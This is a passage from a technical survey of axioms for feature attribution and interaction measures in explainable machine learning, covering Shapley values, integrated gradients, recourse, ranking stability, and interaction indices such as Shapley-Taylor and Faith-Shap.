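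*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Under the test in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), irrelevant features should get a Shapley value of zero and relevant features should get a nonzero value.

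The table gives three of their counterexamples, all with features that are 0 or 1. They remove a feature by averaging over its two values with equal weight instead of using a baseline. The last column shows a repair explained below.

| The output is 1 exactly when | Input and output | Relevant features | Shapley values, in order | Repaired values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, and x2 or x3 is 1 | (0, 0, 1), output 0 | 1 | −0.417, −0.042, 0.083 | 1, 0, 0 |
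| x3 = 0 and x1 = 1, or x3 = 1 and x2 = 1 | (1, 1, 1), output 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.125, 0.375, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| x4 = 1, and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1), output 0 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |

The zero in the middle row comes from the cancellation described above. Feature 3 determines which of the other two features sets the output. Fixing feature 3 lowers the average output by 1/4 when only feature 1 is already fixed, raises it by 1/4 when only feature 2 is already fixed, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

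The results in the other two rows have a different cause. In the top row, x1 = 0 alone determines the prediction, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But if x1 is unknown, learning that x3 = 1 raises the average output from 3/8 to 1/2, and the Shapley value includes such cases. The dummy axiom does not apply because the classifier uses feature 3 for other inputs. A fixed baseline would not help either. With the baseline (1, 1, 0), the attributions in the top row are −5/6, −1/3 and 1/6, so feature 3 still gets credit.

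Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the problem in the bottom row, where the irrelevant feature has the largest score, can occur with any number of features from four up. They are less convincing on how often such problems arise. Their lower bound guarantees that a relevant feature scores zero in at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five features. The bound is loose, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that misleading scores are rather frequent in Boolean classifiers, but neither result shows how often they occur in trained models.

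*Explainability is NOT a Game* also mentions a proposed measure that respects relevance, but says its relation to the Shapley value is unclear. A direct fix is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function, setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. If adding feature i makes a set sufficient, some minimal sufficient set contains i, so an irrelevant feature never changes v and gets zero. A relevant feature completes at least one minimal sufficient set and never lowers v, so its score is positive. However, these scores sum to 1 regardless of the model's output, and they are not linear in the model. They also reflect only whether a set of features guarantees the predicted class, so they no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

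### Scores that are never negative

Heat maps and bar charts of "importance" often show only non-negative scores, which no useful linear method can produce directly. Linearity requires A_i(−F) = −A_i(F), so if neither score can be negative, both must be zero. This holds for every model F, so the only linear method with non-negative scores is the one that gives every feature zero. Completeness conflicts with non-negative scores even without linearity, because the attributions must sum to a negative number whenever the model's output is lower at the input than at the baseline.

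Cost sharing avoids the problem by excluding −F. The Shapley value is both linear and non-negative on the class of cost functions that never fall as demand rises, provided these functions are only added together or multiplied by positive numbers. Most machine-learning models do not belong to such a class.

The common alternative is to compute signed attributions and then take absolute values. This loses additivity, because feature 1 scores 1 in both x1 and −x1 but 0 in their sum, the zero model. It also can't undo cancellation within the signed attributions. Feature 1's attribution in x1 − 2·x1·x2 is zero, and so is its absolute value.

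Whether the lost sign matters depends on the task. Srinivas and Fleuret's image method, FullGrad, takes absolute values of its components and adds them into one map. When the researchers blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs, FullGrad's choices changed the network's output least. But it did poorly at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, which requires knowing which pixels count for the 8 and which count against the 3. A version without absolute values did much better at that task but worse on the main tests.

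### Rising with the feature, or sharing in proportion

Demand monotonicity requires that, if F never falls as x_i rises, raising x_i at the input does not lower the attribution A_i. For example, if a bank's credit score never falls as income rises, an applicant whose income goes up, with everything else unchanged, would be puzzled to see the attribution to income go down. The name comes from cost sharing, where x_i is the amount a customer demands.

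The Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies monotonicity, meaning that if a model's output never decreases as feature i increases, then increasing feature i never lowers its attribution. The attribution is a weighted average of the marginal contributions v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and only the first term depends on the input value of feature i. Increasing that value cannot lower the first term, so it cannot lower the average.

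Integrated gradients does not satisfy it. Take min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0). At (2, 3), x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line, so feature 1 gets the whole 2. At (4, 3), x2 is the smaller value, so feature 2 gets the whole 3. Raising x1 from 2 to 4 has cut its attribution from 2 to 0. The Shapley value gives feature 1 a share of 1 at the first input and 1.5 at the second. (*The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the Shapley value of the minimum at (5, 1) as 2.5 and −1.5. This is a slip, since the formula gives 0.5 each, and a negative share would violate the monotonicity that the paper attributes to the method.)

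The guarantee depends on how one removes features. The same paper considers the model 100·x + y, where (x, y) is equally likely to be (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). With the conditional value function, the attribution to y falls from about 16.1 at (1, 0) to about −7.9 at (1, 1), although the output rises with y.

In return, integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, the axiom from the previous section under which features share in proportion to their values whenever the baseline is zero and the output depends only on their sum. One might hope for a third method that satisfies both. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, rule it out. They study cost-sharing methods that satisfy additivity and dummy, and add four axioms: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, proportionality and a cap on each customer's share when the goods are interchangeable. Only three pairs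 of these are compatible:

| Compatible pair | Methods that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Random-order values, including the Shapley value |
| Scale invariance and proportionality | Aumann-Shapley pricing, the source of integrated gradients |
| Demand monotonicity and the cap | Serial cost sharing |

Demand monotonicity and proportionality conflict if we assume completeness, linearity, dummy and the usual cost-sharing rule that no share is negative when costs never fall. The argument uses the baseline (0, 0) and the function F = min(x1, x2, 1), and starts from the input (1, 9).

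1. The function M = min(x1 + x2, 2) depends only on the sum and equals 2. By proportionality, feature 1 gets a tenth of it, or 0.2.
2. Let D be the amount by which min(x1, 1) exceeds x2, or 0 if it does not. D rises with x1 only where x1 + x2 is below 2, and there M rises just as fast. D never rises with x2. So M − D never falls as either feature rises, its shares cannot be negative, and feature 1 gets at most 0.2 of D.
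3. The function min(x1, 1) uses only feature 1, so feature 1 gets all of it, which is 1. Since F = min(x1, 1) − D, feature 1 gets at least 0.8 of F.
4. Raise x1 from 1 to 9. By demand monotonicity, feature 1 still gets at least 0.8 at (9, 9).

If we exchange the features and start from (9, 1), the same steps show that feature 2 gets at least 0.8 at (9, 9). The shares then sum to at least 1.6, which contradicts completeness because F equals 1 at (9, 9).

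Serial cost sharing, the least familiar of the three methods, raises all the features together at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its own value. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), each feature gets half of the first 8 and feature 1 gets the rest, so the shares are 212 and 4. This split is more unequal than under either of the other two methods. Because "the same speed" depends on units, the serial method gives different answers for the same length in metres and in feet, which makes it awkward for models that mix incomes with ages.

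The choice is therefore mostly between the first two rows of the table, and it depends on the field. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) describes proportionality as desirable in computer vision. *Explaining Risks* (2025) describes monotonicity as one of the most important kinds of domain knowledge in finance. It notes that the Shapley value with a fixed baseline also gives feature j at least as large an attribution as feature i if j adds at least as much as i to every group of features that contains neither. Demand monotonicity seems more important than proportionality for a credit score, because applicants can compare explanations before and after a change in income.

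### Full credit for redundant features

Completeness can conflict with the requirement that each feature get at least as much credit as it can achieve alone. Suppose either of two smoke detectors is enough to set off an alarm, and both detect smoke. This can be modeled as max(x1, x2), with features that are 0 or 1. Each feature alone produces an output of 1, so the attributions must sum to at least 2. But both features together also produce an output of 1, so completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1. The same conflict arises in any model where the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect, and it does not depend on linearity.

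Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that completeness then undervalues important features. Their main example has eight features, each 0 or 1:

f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8).

With all features present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 8 can contribute more than feature 4, but its Shapley value is lower, at 10/4 compared with 13/4. Features 5, 6 and 7 can each supply 6 of the 7, so feature 8 gets a quarter of that 6 plus the remaining 1. Feature 4's substitutes can each supply only 1 of the 4, so it gets a quarter of that 1 plus the remaining 3.

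A function that levels off has the same effect. In 10·σ(7·x1 + 6·x2) + 10·σ(2·x3 + 0.1·x4), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, either of the first two features alone can bring the first term close to its maximum. Feature 1 gets 2.51 and feature 3 gets 3.73, although feature 1 has the larger effect on its own.

Their replacement starts from a different way of writing the Shapley value. For two features i and j and a group T without them, the interaction is the amount by which the presence of j changes the effect of i:

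I_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

A feature's Shapley value equals its effect alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with every other feature. For n features, an interaction given a group of t features has weight 1/(n · C(n − 1, t)), where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t features from n − 1. Chang and colleagues define Aggregated Positive Interactions by the same formula, but with every negative interaction replaced by zero.

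In the example with the two maxima, a feature's effect never grows when other features are added, so no interaction is positive and the method assigns each feature the effect it has alone. Feature 8 gets 7 and feature 4 gets 4. In the sigmoid example, features 1 and 3 get 4.99 and 3.81. If no interaction is negative, the method gives the Shapley value.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement gives up completeness. In the eight-feature example, the scores sum to 32 for an output of 11. The method also loses linearity, which they do not mention. For features that are 0 or 1, max(x1, x2) equals x1 + x2 − x1·x2, and the method gives each feature 1. For x1·x2, it gives each feature 1/2. The two models sum to x1 + x2, so linearity requires a score of 1.5 for each feature, but the method gives 1. It still satisfies the dummy and symmetry axioms.

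The replacement can also give a score of zero to a feature that lowers the output. In x1 − 2·x1·x2, it gives feature 1 a score of 1, where the Shapley value gave 0. But it gives feature 2 a score of 0, although adding it to feature 1 changes the output from 1 to −1. Chang and colleagues intend a zero to mean only that a feature cannot raise the output. They warn against dropping every negative interaction in tasks such as regression, where a decrease is also meaningful.

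Their experiments suggest the method finds compact sets of useful features. They divided images into 400 patches and inserted the patches in order of score until an image classifier's class probabilities nearly matched those for the full image. This took 203 patches on average with the new method, 272 with KernelSHAP (a standard way to estimate Shapley values), 282 with their own estimate of the Shapley value and 343 with integrated gradients. KernelSHAP sometimes did better on another test, which measured the class score after inserting high-ranked patches or deleting low-ranked ones.

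### One ranking for every retrained model

The conflicts so far concern a single model. But analysts often use attributions to learn about their data, and for that purpose an explanation should still hold after the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues study rankings of features by global importance, such as the average absolute Shapley value over many cases. They want a ranking to be faithful to each model, stable (the same for every model the training procedure might produce) and what they call "complete" (placing one feature of every pair above the other).

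Suppose two features are strongly correlated. The model from one training run may rely mostly on the first, and the model from another run mostly on the second, with equally good predictions. Two such models are enough for the proof: f, where feature j is more important, and g, where feature k is. A decisive ranking must put one of the two features higher, say j. A stable ranking must then put j higher for g as well. But k is more important in g, so the ranking is not faithful to g.

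Here "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses a model's own order. Caraker and colleagues' written definition is stronger, because it requires the ranking to put j above k whenever j has the higher score in the model. Under that definition, faithfulness and stability conflict even without the third property. If j scores higher in model f and k scores higher in model g, a stable ranking would have to put j above k and also k above j. Declaring a tie avoids the conflict only under the weaker definition.

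The theorem follows almost by definition once two models rank a pair of features differently, so its importance depends on how often that happens. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of its models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

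The problem is common, but these figures don't show that most rankings are unreliable. A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, and datasets with many features have many more pairs. The test also counts pairs of features that hardly matter to the model. The paper gives the survey's power to detect instability as about 60% in one place and 32% in another, so its suggestion that the true share is 75–85% is uncertain. Individual cases can still be serious. In a standard breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in the ranking at a rate of 48% across 50 models.

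The remedy, called DASH, averages the importance scores of many separately trained models. In simulations with correlated features, pairs changed order 16–19% of the time with single models and 3–4% with averages over 25 models. In theory, interchangeable features tie, but only if each dominates in equally many models. In practice their averages will differ slightly, and by symmetry either feature is equally likely to come out ahead, however many models one averages. An analyst therefore has to decide when a difference is too small to count. Caraker and colleagues recommend a significance test on at least five models.

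Averaging also makes the ranking describe what models of this kind tend to learn from the data, rather than what one model learned. This suits a scientist looking for predictors of a disease, but a bank that must tell an applicant why its deployed model refused a loan still needs the attributions for that one model.

### Advice that does not jump

People who receive an unfavourable decision often want to know what to change, which researchers call recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats an attribution as a direction in which to move, where a positive score means increasing the feature and a negative one means decreasing it. Suppose a user can move at most a distance δ and wants to raise the output by at least τ. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that achieves this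 whenever one is within reach. It is robust if the attributions vary continuously with the input, so that people in nearly the same position do not receive opposite advice.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable way of measuring what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. The proof idea needs only the model x², here with δ = 1 and τ = 0.5:

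- Moving right by 1 changes the output by 2x + 1, so it helps enough only if x is at least −0.25.
- Moving left by 1 changes the output by 1 − 2x, so it helps enough only if x is at most 0.25.
- The attribution must therefore be negative to the left of −0.25 and positive to the right of 0.25. In between, either direction works, but a score of zero does not, because it points nowhere.

A continuous function cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so the attribution must jump somewhere.

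The theorem assumes neither completeness nor linearity, but completeness makes the conflict worse. With one feature, it fixes the attribution at F(x) − F(x′). For F(x) = x² with baseline 0, the attribution is x², which is positive on both sides of zero. At x = −2, a user who follows the attribution would increase x, which lowers the output. Fokkema and colleagues use the function exp(−x²) to make a similar point about integrated gradients.

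They also describe an automatic check of passport-style photographs that requires enough contrast between the person and the background. If the two are equally bright, the applicant could fix the photograph by making the background either darker or lighter. Gradient-based methods give every pixel of such a photograph a score of zero, so the scores don't show the applicant what to change.

A counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input with the desired outcome, always provides recourse when recourse is possible. It is not robust, because it can change abruptly where two different accepted inputs are equally near. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, since the explanation is meant to provide recourse. Both properties can be kept if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. The nearest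 accepted input is then unique and changes continuously with the user's input. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but adding a single squared feature can break it. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting all the directions that would work, so that the applicant with the low-contrast photograph would learn that either a darker or a lighter background is acceptable.

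## Can an interaction measure be both complete and linear?

Yes, the Möbius coefficients are both complete and linear. They are complete because they sum to the total change in output. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 6, and the total change is 9. They are linear in the model because each one adds and subtracts values of v in a fixed pattern. A group that contains an unused feature has a coefficient of zero, and features that play the same role have matching coefficients.

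In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal treat the Möbius coefficients as an interaction index in their own right. The axiom that separates them from related indices is that the interaction within a group must not depend on any player outside it.

The full list is hard to use because it has 2^n − 1 entries for n features. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,575 non-empty groups of words, but only 210 single words and pairs. Stopping at pairs makes the list easier to read and keeps linearity, but loses completeness. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the shortened list contains only zeros, although the output has changed by 1. A complete measure with a cap on group size must therefore divide the coefficients of large groups among smaller ones, and the axioms allow many ways to do this.

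### All the measures of order 2

Consider an order-2 index, which gives numbers to single features and pairs. Four axioms narrow it down as follows.

1. As in the proof of Shapley's theorem, linearity lets the index's values on product games determine its values on all models.
2. In the product game for a set T of t features, the dummy axiom gives zero to every feature outside T and to every pair that contains one.
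3. The features in T are interchangeable. By symmetry, each of them gets the same weight p_t, and each pair inside T gets the same weight q_t.
4. T contains t features and t(t − 1)/2 pairs, and the output changes by 1. Interaction completeness therefore requires

t·p_t + (t(t − 1)/2)·q_t = 1.

The third step needs a slightly stronger symmetry axiom than the one for single features. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, require that renaming the players change only the names attached to the numbers. Without this axiom, the pair in x1·x2 could get a different weight than the pair in x3·x4.

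For t = 1 there are no pairs, so p_1 = 1. For each t from 2 up, the equation has two unknowns, so we can choose one of them freely. Every choice gives a valid index:

I_i(v) = the sum of p_t·m(T) over all sets T that contain i,

I_ij(v) = the sum of q_t·m(T) over all sets T that contain both i and j,

where t is the size of T. The index is linear because the coefficients are linear in v. An unused feature gets zero because all the coefficients of its groups are zero. The index is complete because each coefficient m(T) enters the total with the weight t·p_t + (t(t − 1)/2)·q_t, which equals 1.

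With ten features there are nine free weights, so infinitely many order-2 indices satisfy all four axioms. An order-1 index has no pairs, so the equation reduces to t·p_t = 1, which gives p_t = 1/t, the Shapley value. Higher orders add more unknowns to the equations, so the axioms leave more weights free. With ten features, an order-3 index has 17 free weights.

In the running example only p_2 matters. Feature 1 gets 1 + 6·p_2, feature 2 gets 2 + 6·p_2, and the pair gets 6 − 12·p_2:

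| p_2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | −6 |

Every row sums to 9. In the last row, each feature gets what it adds when the other is already present. That counts the 6 twice, and the pair's −6 corrects for it. The row satisfies all four axioms, but its interaction term is negative even though the two features reinforce each other.

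Fujimoto and colleagues' dummy partnership axiom, a stronger version of the dummy axiom, rules out all rows but the first. It applies to groups of features that have an effect only when all of them are present, and whose joint effect doesn't depend on any other feature. The interaction of such a group must equal its whole effect. Features 1 and 2 form such a group in x1·x2, so q_2 must be 1 and p_2 must be 0. But an order-2 index doesn't assign a value to a group of three, so the weights for larger products remain free. The published measures Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap each add a requirement that fixes these weights.

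### Shapley values leave nothing for the pairs

Many analysts already report Shapley values and would like to add numbers for pairs without changing those values. Keeping them means setting p_t = 1/t, which makes the first term of the weight equation equal to 1, so q_t must be 0 for every t ≥ 2. By linearity, every pair then gets zero in every model.

The product x1·x2 shows how serious this problem is. At (1, 1) the output is 1, but it would be 0 if either feature were 0, so the features clearly interact. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each, which already sum to 1. A complete measure that keeps these values must therefore assign the pair an interaction of zero.

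Linearity plays no part in this clash. For x1·x2, completeness alone requires

1/2 + 1/2 + I_12 = 1,

and this equation involves only one model, so there is no sum of models for the linearity axiom to constrain. Giving up linearity would therefore not help.

For larger models, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the Shapley values already add up to the total, so the remaining interactions would have to sum to zero. Without linearity, some of them could still be nonzero. In x1·x2 − x3·x4, for example, a non-linear measure could give 1 to the first pair and −1 to the second, which cancel. But the same measure would have to give 0 to the pair in x1·x2 alone, which makes its values for the larger model hard to take seriously.

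Like Shapley values, any attribution that is complete on its own leaves nothing for the pair in x1·x2. This includes rules that add features in a fixed order. The Banzhaf value is not complete in general, but it also leaves nothing for this pair because it gives each feature 1/2. For x1·x2·x3, it leaves 1/4 unexplained, which would give each pair only 1/12 if split equally.

Two kinds of completeness conflict here. One requires the scores for single features to sum to the total, and the other requires the scores for single features and pairs together to sum to it. Both can hold only if the pair scores sum to zero, so a designer who wants informative pair scores has to give up one kind of completeness.

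### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index keeps the Shapley values but does not satisfy interaction completeness. Guillermo Owen defined it for pairs in 1972, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch extended it to larger groups, and he and Roubens gave axioms for it in a 1999 paper.

The index is built from the joint effect of a group S when the features in T are already present:

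Δ_S v(T) = the sum, over all subsets L of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L).

For a single feature, this is its marginal contribution to T, and for a pair it is the interaction I_ij(T) from the previous section. If T is empty, it is the Möbius coefficient m(S). The index is a weighted average of these effects:

I_S(v) = the sum, over all sets T that share no feature with S, of |T|!·(n − |T| − |S|)!/(n − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S v(T).

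*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes a random process that produces these weights. The process merges the features of S into one player, adds all the players in random order, and computes Δ_S for the set of players that came before the merged one.

This description also gives the index's weights on product games. In a product of t features that include S, the joint effect Δ_S is 1 if the other t − |S| features have already arrived and 0 if any is missing. The artificial player comes last among these t − |S| + 1 players with probability 1/(t − |S| + 1). By linearity,

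I_S(v) = the sum of m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) over all sets T that contain S.

A single feature therefore has weight p_t = 1/t, as in the Shapley value, and a pair has weight q_t = 1/(t − 1). In the running example, the features get 4 and 5 and the pair gets 6. These sum to 15 instead of 9 because the surplus of 6 counts twice, once split between the features and once in the pair.

The excess grows with the number of features in the product. In a product of t features, the single-feature values sum to 1 and the pair values sum to a further t/2, so with ten features the pair values alone sum to 5 when the output is 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call these values inflated and note that there is no simple way to correct them, because a real model mixes products of different sizes.

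Like the Shapley value, the exact index requires the value of v for all 2^n sets of features, so it has to be estimated for large models. Linearity helps with the estimation. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) sample some values of v and fit decision trees to them. By linearity, the index of v equals the index of the trees plus the index of the trees' error. For each group of features, they compute the index of the trees exactly, in time proportional to the size of the trees, and estimate the index of the error from the samples.

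The method had lower errors than two leading alternatives across 54 datasets, but the correction helps less for larger groups. The bound on its variance grows in proportion to n for pairs and n² for triples, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. This split is possible only with a linear index.

### The recursive axiom

Without interaction completeness, another rule has to set the weights of the pairs. Grabisch and Roubens merge two players, i and j, into one. The merged player's value should equal the value of i in the game without j, plus the value of j in the game without i, plus their interaction. In the running example, the merged player gets 9 and the features get 1 and 2 without each other, so their interaction is 6.

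They generalise this to groups of any size in two ways, and prove that the two versions are equivalent for indices that satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry. The better-known version is the recursive axiom. For any feature j in S,

I_S(v) = I_{S∖j}(v with j always present) − I_{S∖j}(v with j always absent).

In the running example, feature 1 is worth 7 when feature 2 is always present and 1 when feature 2 is always absent, and the difference is again 6. Repeating this step reduces a group of any size to single features, so the Shapley values determine the whole index.

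For order-2 indices, the recursive axiom requires q_t = p_(t−1), because a product of t features becomes a product of t − 1 features when one of them is always present, and becomes zero when that feature is always absent. The Shapley weight p_t = 1/t therefore gives the pair weight q_t = 1/(t − 1). Applying the same rule to the Banzhaf value gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom serves only to make the index unique. Fujimoto and colleagues call it technical and "tailor-made", and replace it with an axiom about partnerships, which are groups of players that have no effect until all their members are present. The new axiom requires the interaction of a partnership to equal the value of the group merged into one player. In x1·x2·x3, for example, features 1 and 2 are a partnership. Merging them leaves a product of two players, each with a Shapley value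 of 1/2, and the index also gives the pair 1/2.

This version is easier to defend, because a group that acts only as a unit can reasonably be treated as one player. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the recursive axiom for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy partnership axiom. The objection therefore applies more to the wording of Grabisch and Roubens's axiom than to its implications.

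The recursive axiom and interaction completeness can hold together, so the index is incomplete because of the decision to keep the Shapley values. Putting q_t = p_(t−1) into the weight equation gives a measure that satisfies both axioms. Its weights for single features are 1, 0, 1/3, −1/4, 0.7 and about −1.58 for products of one to six features. This measure is impractical, since a feature's credit swings between positive and negative as the product grows.

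Keeping the Shapley values does not determine the pair interactions either. The chaining interaction index, which Marichal and Roubens introduced, also has p_t = 1/t but gives each pair 2/t, and it violates the recursive axiom. Fujimoto and colleagues characterise it with an axiom that makes a partnership's interaction a fixed multiple of each member's value, with the multiple depending only on the partnership's size. The table shows the weights of these measures and the sums of their numbers for single features and pairs. A complete measure would have 1 in both of the last two columns.

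| Measure | Each feature in a product of t | Each pair, for t ≥ 2 | Sum for x1·x2 | Sum for x1·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with zero for every pair | 1/t | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chaining interaction index | 1/t | 2/t | 2 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2^(t−1) | 1/2^(t−2) | 2 | 2.25 |

### Two meanings of "efficiency"

Some papers list efficiency among the axioms of the Shapley interaction index, while others say the index violates efficiency, because the two groups use "efficiency" for different axioms.

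Fujimoto and colleagues restate the 1999 theorem: an index satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, the recursive axiom and efficiency if and only if it is the Shapley interaction index. Efficiency here is ordinary completeness, which sums over single players only. A reader could easily take it to mean that all the numbers sum to the total, because the list looks like the axioms for the Shapley value with one added. Grabisch and Roubens's own wording is harder to misread because they require the index to agree with the Shapley value on single players. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) uses "efficiency" for the sum over all groups up to the chosen order, which is interaction completeness, and correctly reports that the index lacks it. In the running example, 4 + 5 = 9 satisfies ordinary completeness, but 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 violates interaction completeness.

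Gevaert and Saeys explain why the version for single players suits game theory. The aim there is to divide winnings among the players, and it would make no sense to pay two players individually and then pay them again as a pair. The interaction is extra information about who works well with whom. For a machine-learning model, they think it can make sense to assign part of the output to a group, because nobody has to be paid. (The formula that they print for the Shapley interaction index is actually that of the chaining index. It gives each pair in x1·x2·x3 a value of 2/3 instead of 1/2.)

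### What the lost completeness costs

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the index becomes hard to interpret without completeness. Their main example is a majority vote, whose output is 1 if at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. With three features, the index gives 0 to every pair and −2 to the group of three, although the output never exceeds 1. As the number of features grows, the sum of the index over all groups diverges and keeps changing sign.

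The −2 is the Möbius coefficient of the group of three. Each of the three pairs is enough for a majority and has a coefficient of 1, so the coefficient of the group of three must be −2 to bring the total back to 1. The −2 and the zeros look odd, but incompleteness causes neither. With eleven features, the coefficient of the whole group is −252, and the list of coefficients is still complete.

The pairs score zero because their interactions cancel when averaged. If the third feature is absent, the other two achieve a majority only together, so their interaction is 1. If it is present, either of the others is enough and the second adds nothing, so their interaction is −1. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a zero does not mean there is no interaction, only that the features of the group do not interact simultaneously on average.

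The main loss is that the values no longer sum to the model's output. In the majority vote, the nonzero Möbius coefficients are 1 for each pair and −2 for the group of three, which sum to the output of 1. The Shapley interaction index gives 1/3 to each feature, 0 to each pair and −2 to the group of three. These sum to −1, which does not correspond to anything in the model. This is acceptable for someone who only wants to know whether two features reinforce each other, since the sign and relative size of a pair's value are still informative. It is a serious problem for a chart meant to break a credit score down into parts.

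Subtracting half of each pair's number from each of its two features restores completeness. In the running example, this turns 4, 5 and 6 into 1, 2 and 6, which sum to 9. For t ≥ 2, the weights become p_t = 1/t − 1/2 and q_t = 1/(t − 1), which satisfy the weight equation. However, the single features no longer have their Shapley values, and their new numbers can be misleading. In x1·x2·x3, each feature gets −1/6, although no feature ever lowers the output.

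Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same criticism with the model x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3. Each feature adds 1 by itself, and more than that in the presence of the other two if c is positive. After the subtraction, each feature gets 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3 and a threshold of 3, but those values would make the total 3 + c/2 instead of 3 + c.)

*n*-Shapley values, where *n* is the order, extend this kind of correction to larger groups. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that they satisfy an extended efficiency axiom, which here means interaction completeness. When the order equals the number of features, they become the Möbius coefficients.

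## Which further axiom singles out one interaction measure?

Several axioms can single out one interaction measure, but each singles out a different one. In 2023, when there were three competing definitions of a Shapley-style interaction index, Fumagalli and colleagues called the choice of a unique index an open research question.

These definitions often agree. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and a corrected Shapley interaction index give identical numbers if the model has no interactions among more features than the chosen order. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2, all three give 1 for x1, 2 for x2 and 6 for the pair at order 2.

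With the conditional value function, the theorem also requires independent features, because dependence can create interactions that the model does not contain. In the earlier example, F = x1 and x2 always equals x1. If both features are 1 half the time, the pair has a Möbius coefficient of −1/2 at the input (1, 1).

The extra axiom therefore only has to specify how to divide the coefficients of groups that are too large to report. The simplest case is x1·x2·x3 at order 2, where each measure must divide an output of 1 among three features and three pairs.

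### Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom to keep large interactions out of the scores of small groups. In the product game for a set T, the axiom requires a score of zero for every proper subset of T that is smaller than the order k.

Together with linearity, dummy, symmetry and interaction completeness, this axiom leaves one measure. In the product game for T, the dummy axiom gives zero to every group with a feature outside T. If T has fewer than k features, only T itself can have a nonzero score, and completeness makes that score 1. If T has at least k features, only the groups of exactly k features inside T can have nonzero scores, and symmetry makes these scores equal. Writing C(t, k) for the number of ways to choose k features from t, linearity then gives

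I_S(v) = m(S) if S has fewer than k features,

I_S(v) = the sum of m(T)/C(|T|, k) over all sets T that contain S, if S has k features.

At order 2, each single feature gets the change caused by switching it on first. For x1·x2·x3 that change is 0, so each of the three pairs gets 1/3. At order 1, the formula gives the Shapley value.

Like the Shapley value, the index averages over random orders in which the features arrive. A pair's score is the average joint effect of its two features when the features that arrived before both are present. In x1·x2·x3, the last two features to arrive receive the whole credit in each order, and each pair is equally likely to come last.

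### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from prediction. An order-k index gives an estimate of v(S) for every set S, namely the sum of the scores of all groups inside S. They choose the scores that minimise the weighted squared error

the sum over all sets S of μ(S) · (v(S) − the sum of I_T over all T inside S with at most k features)².

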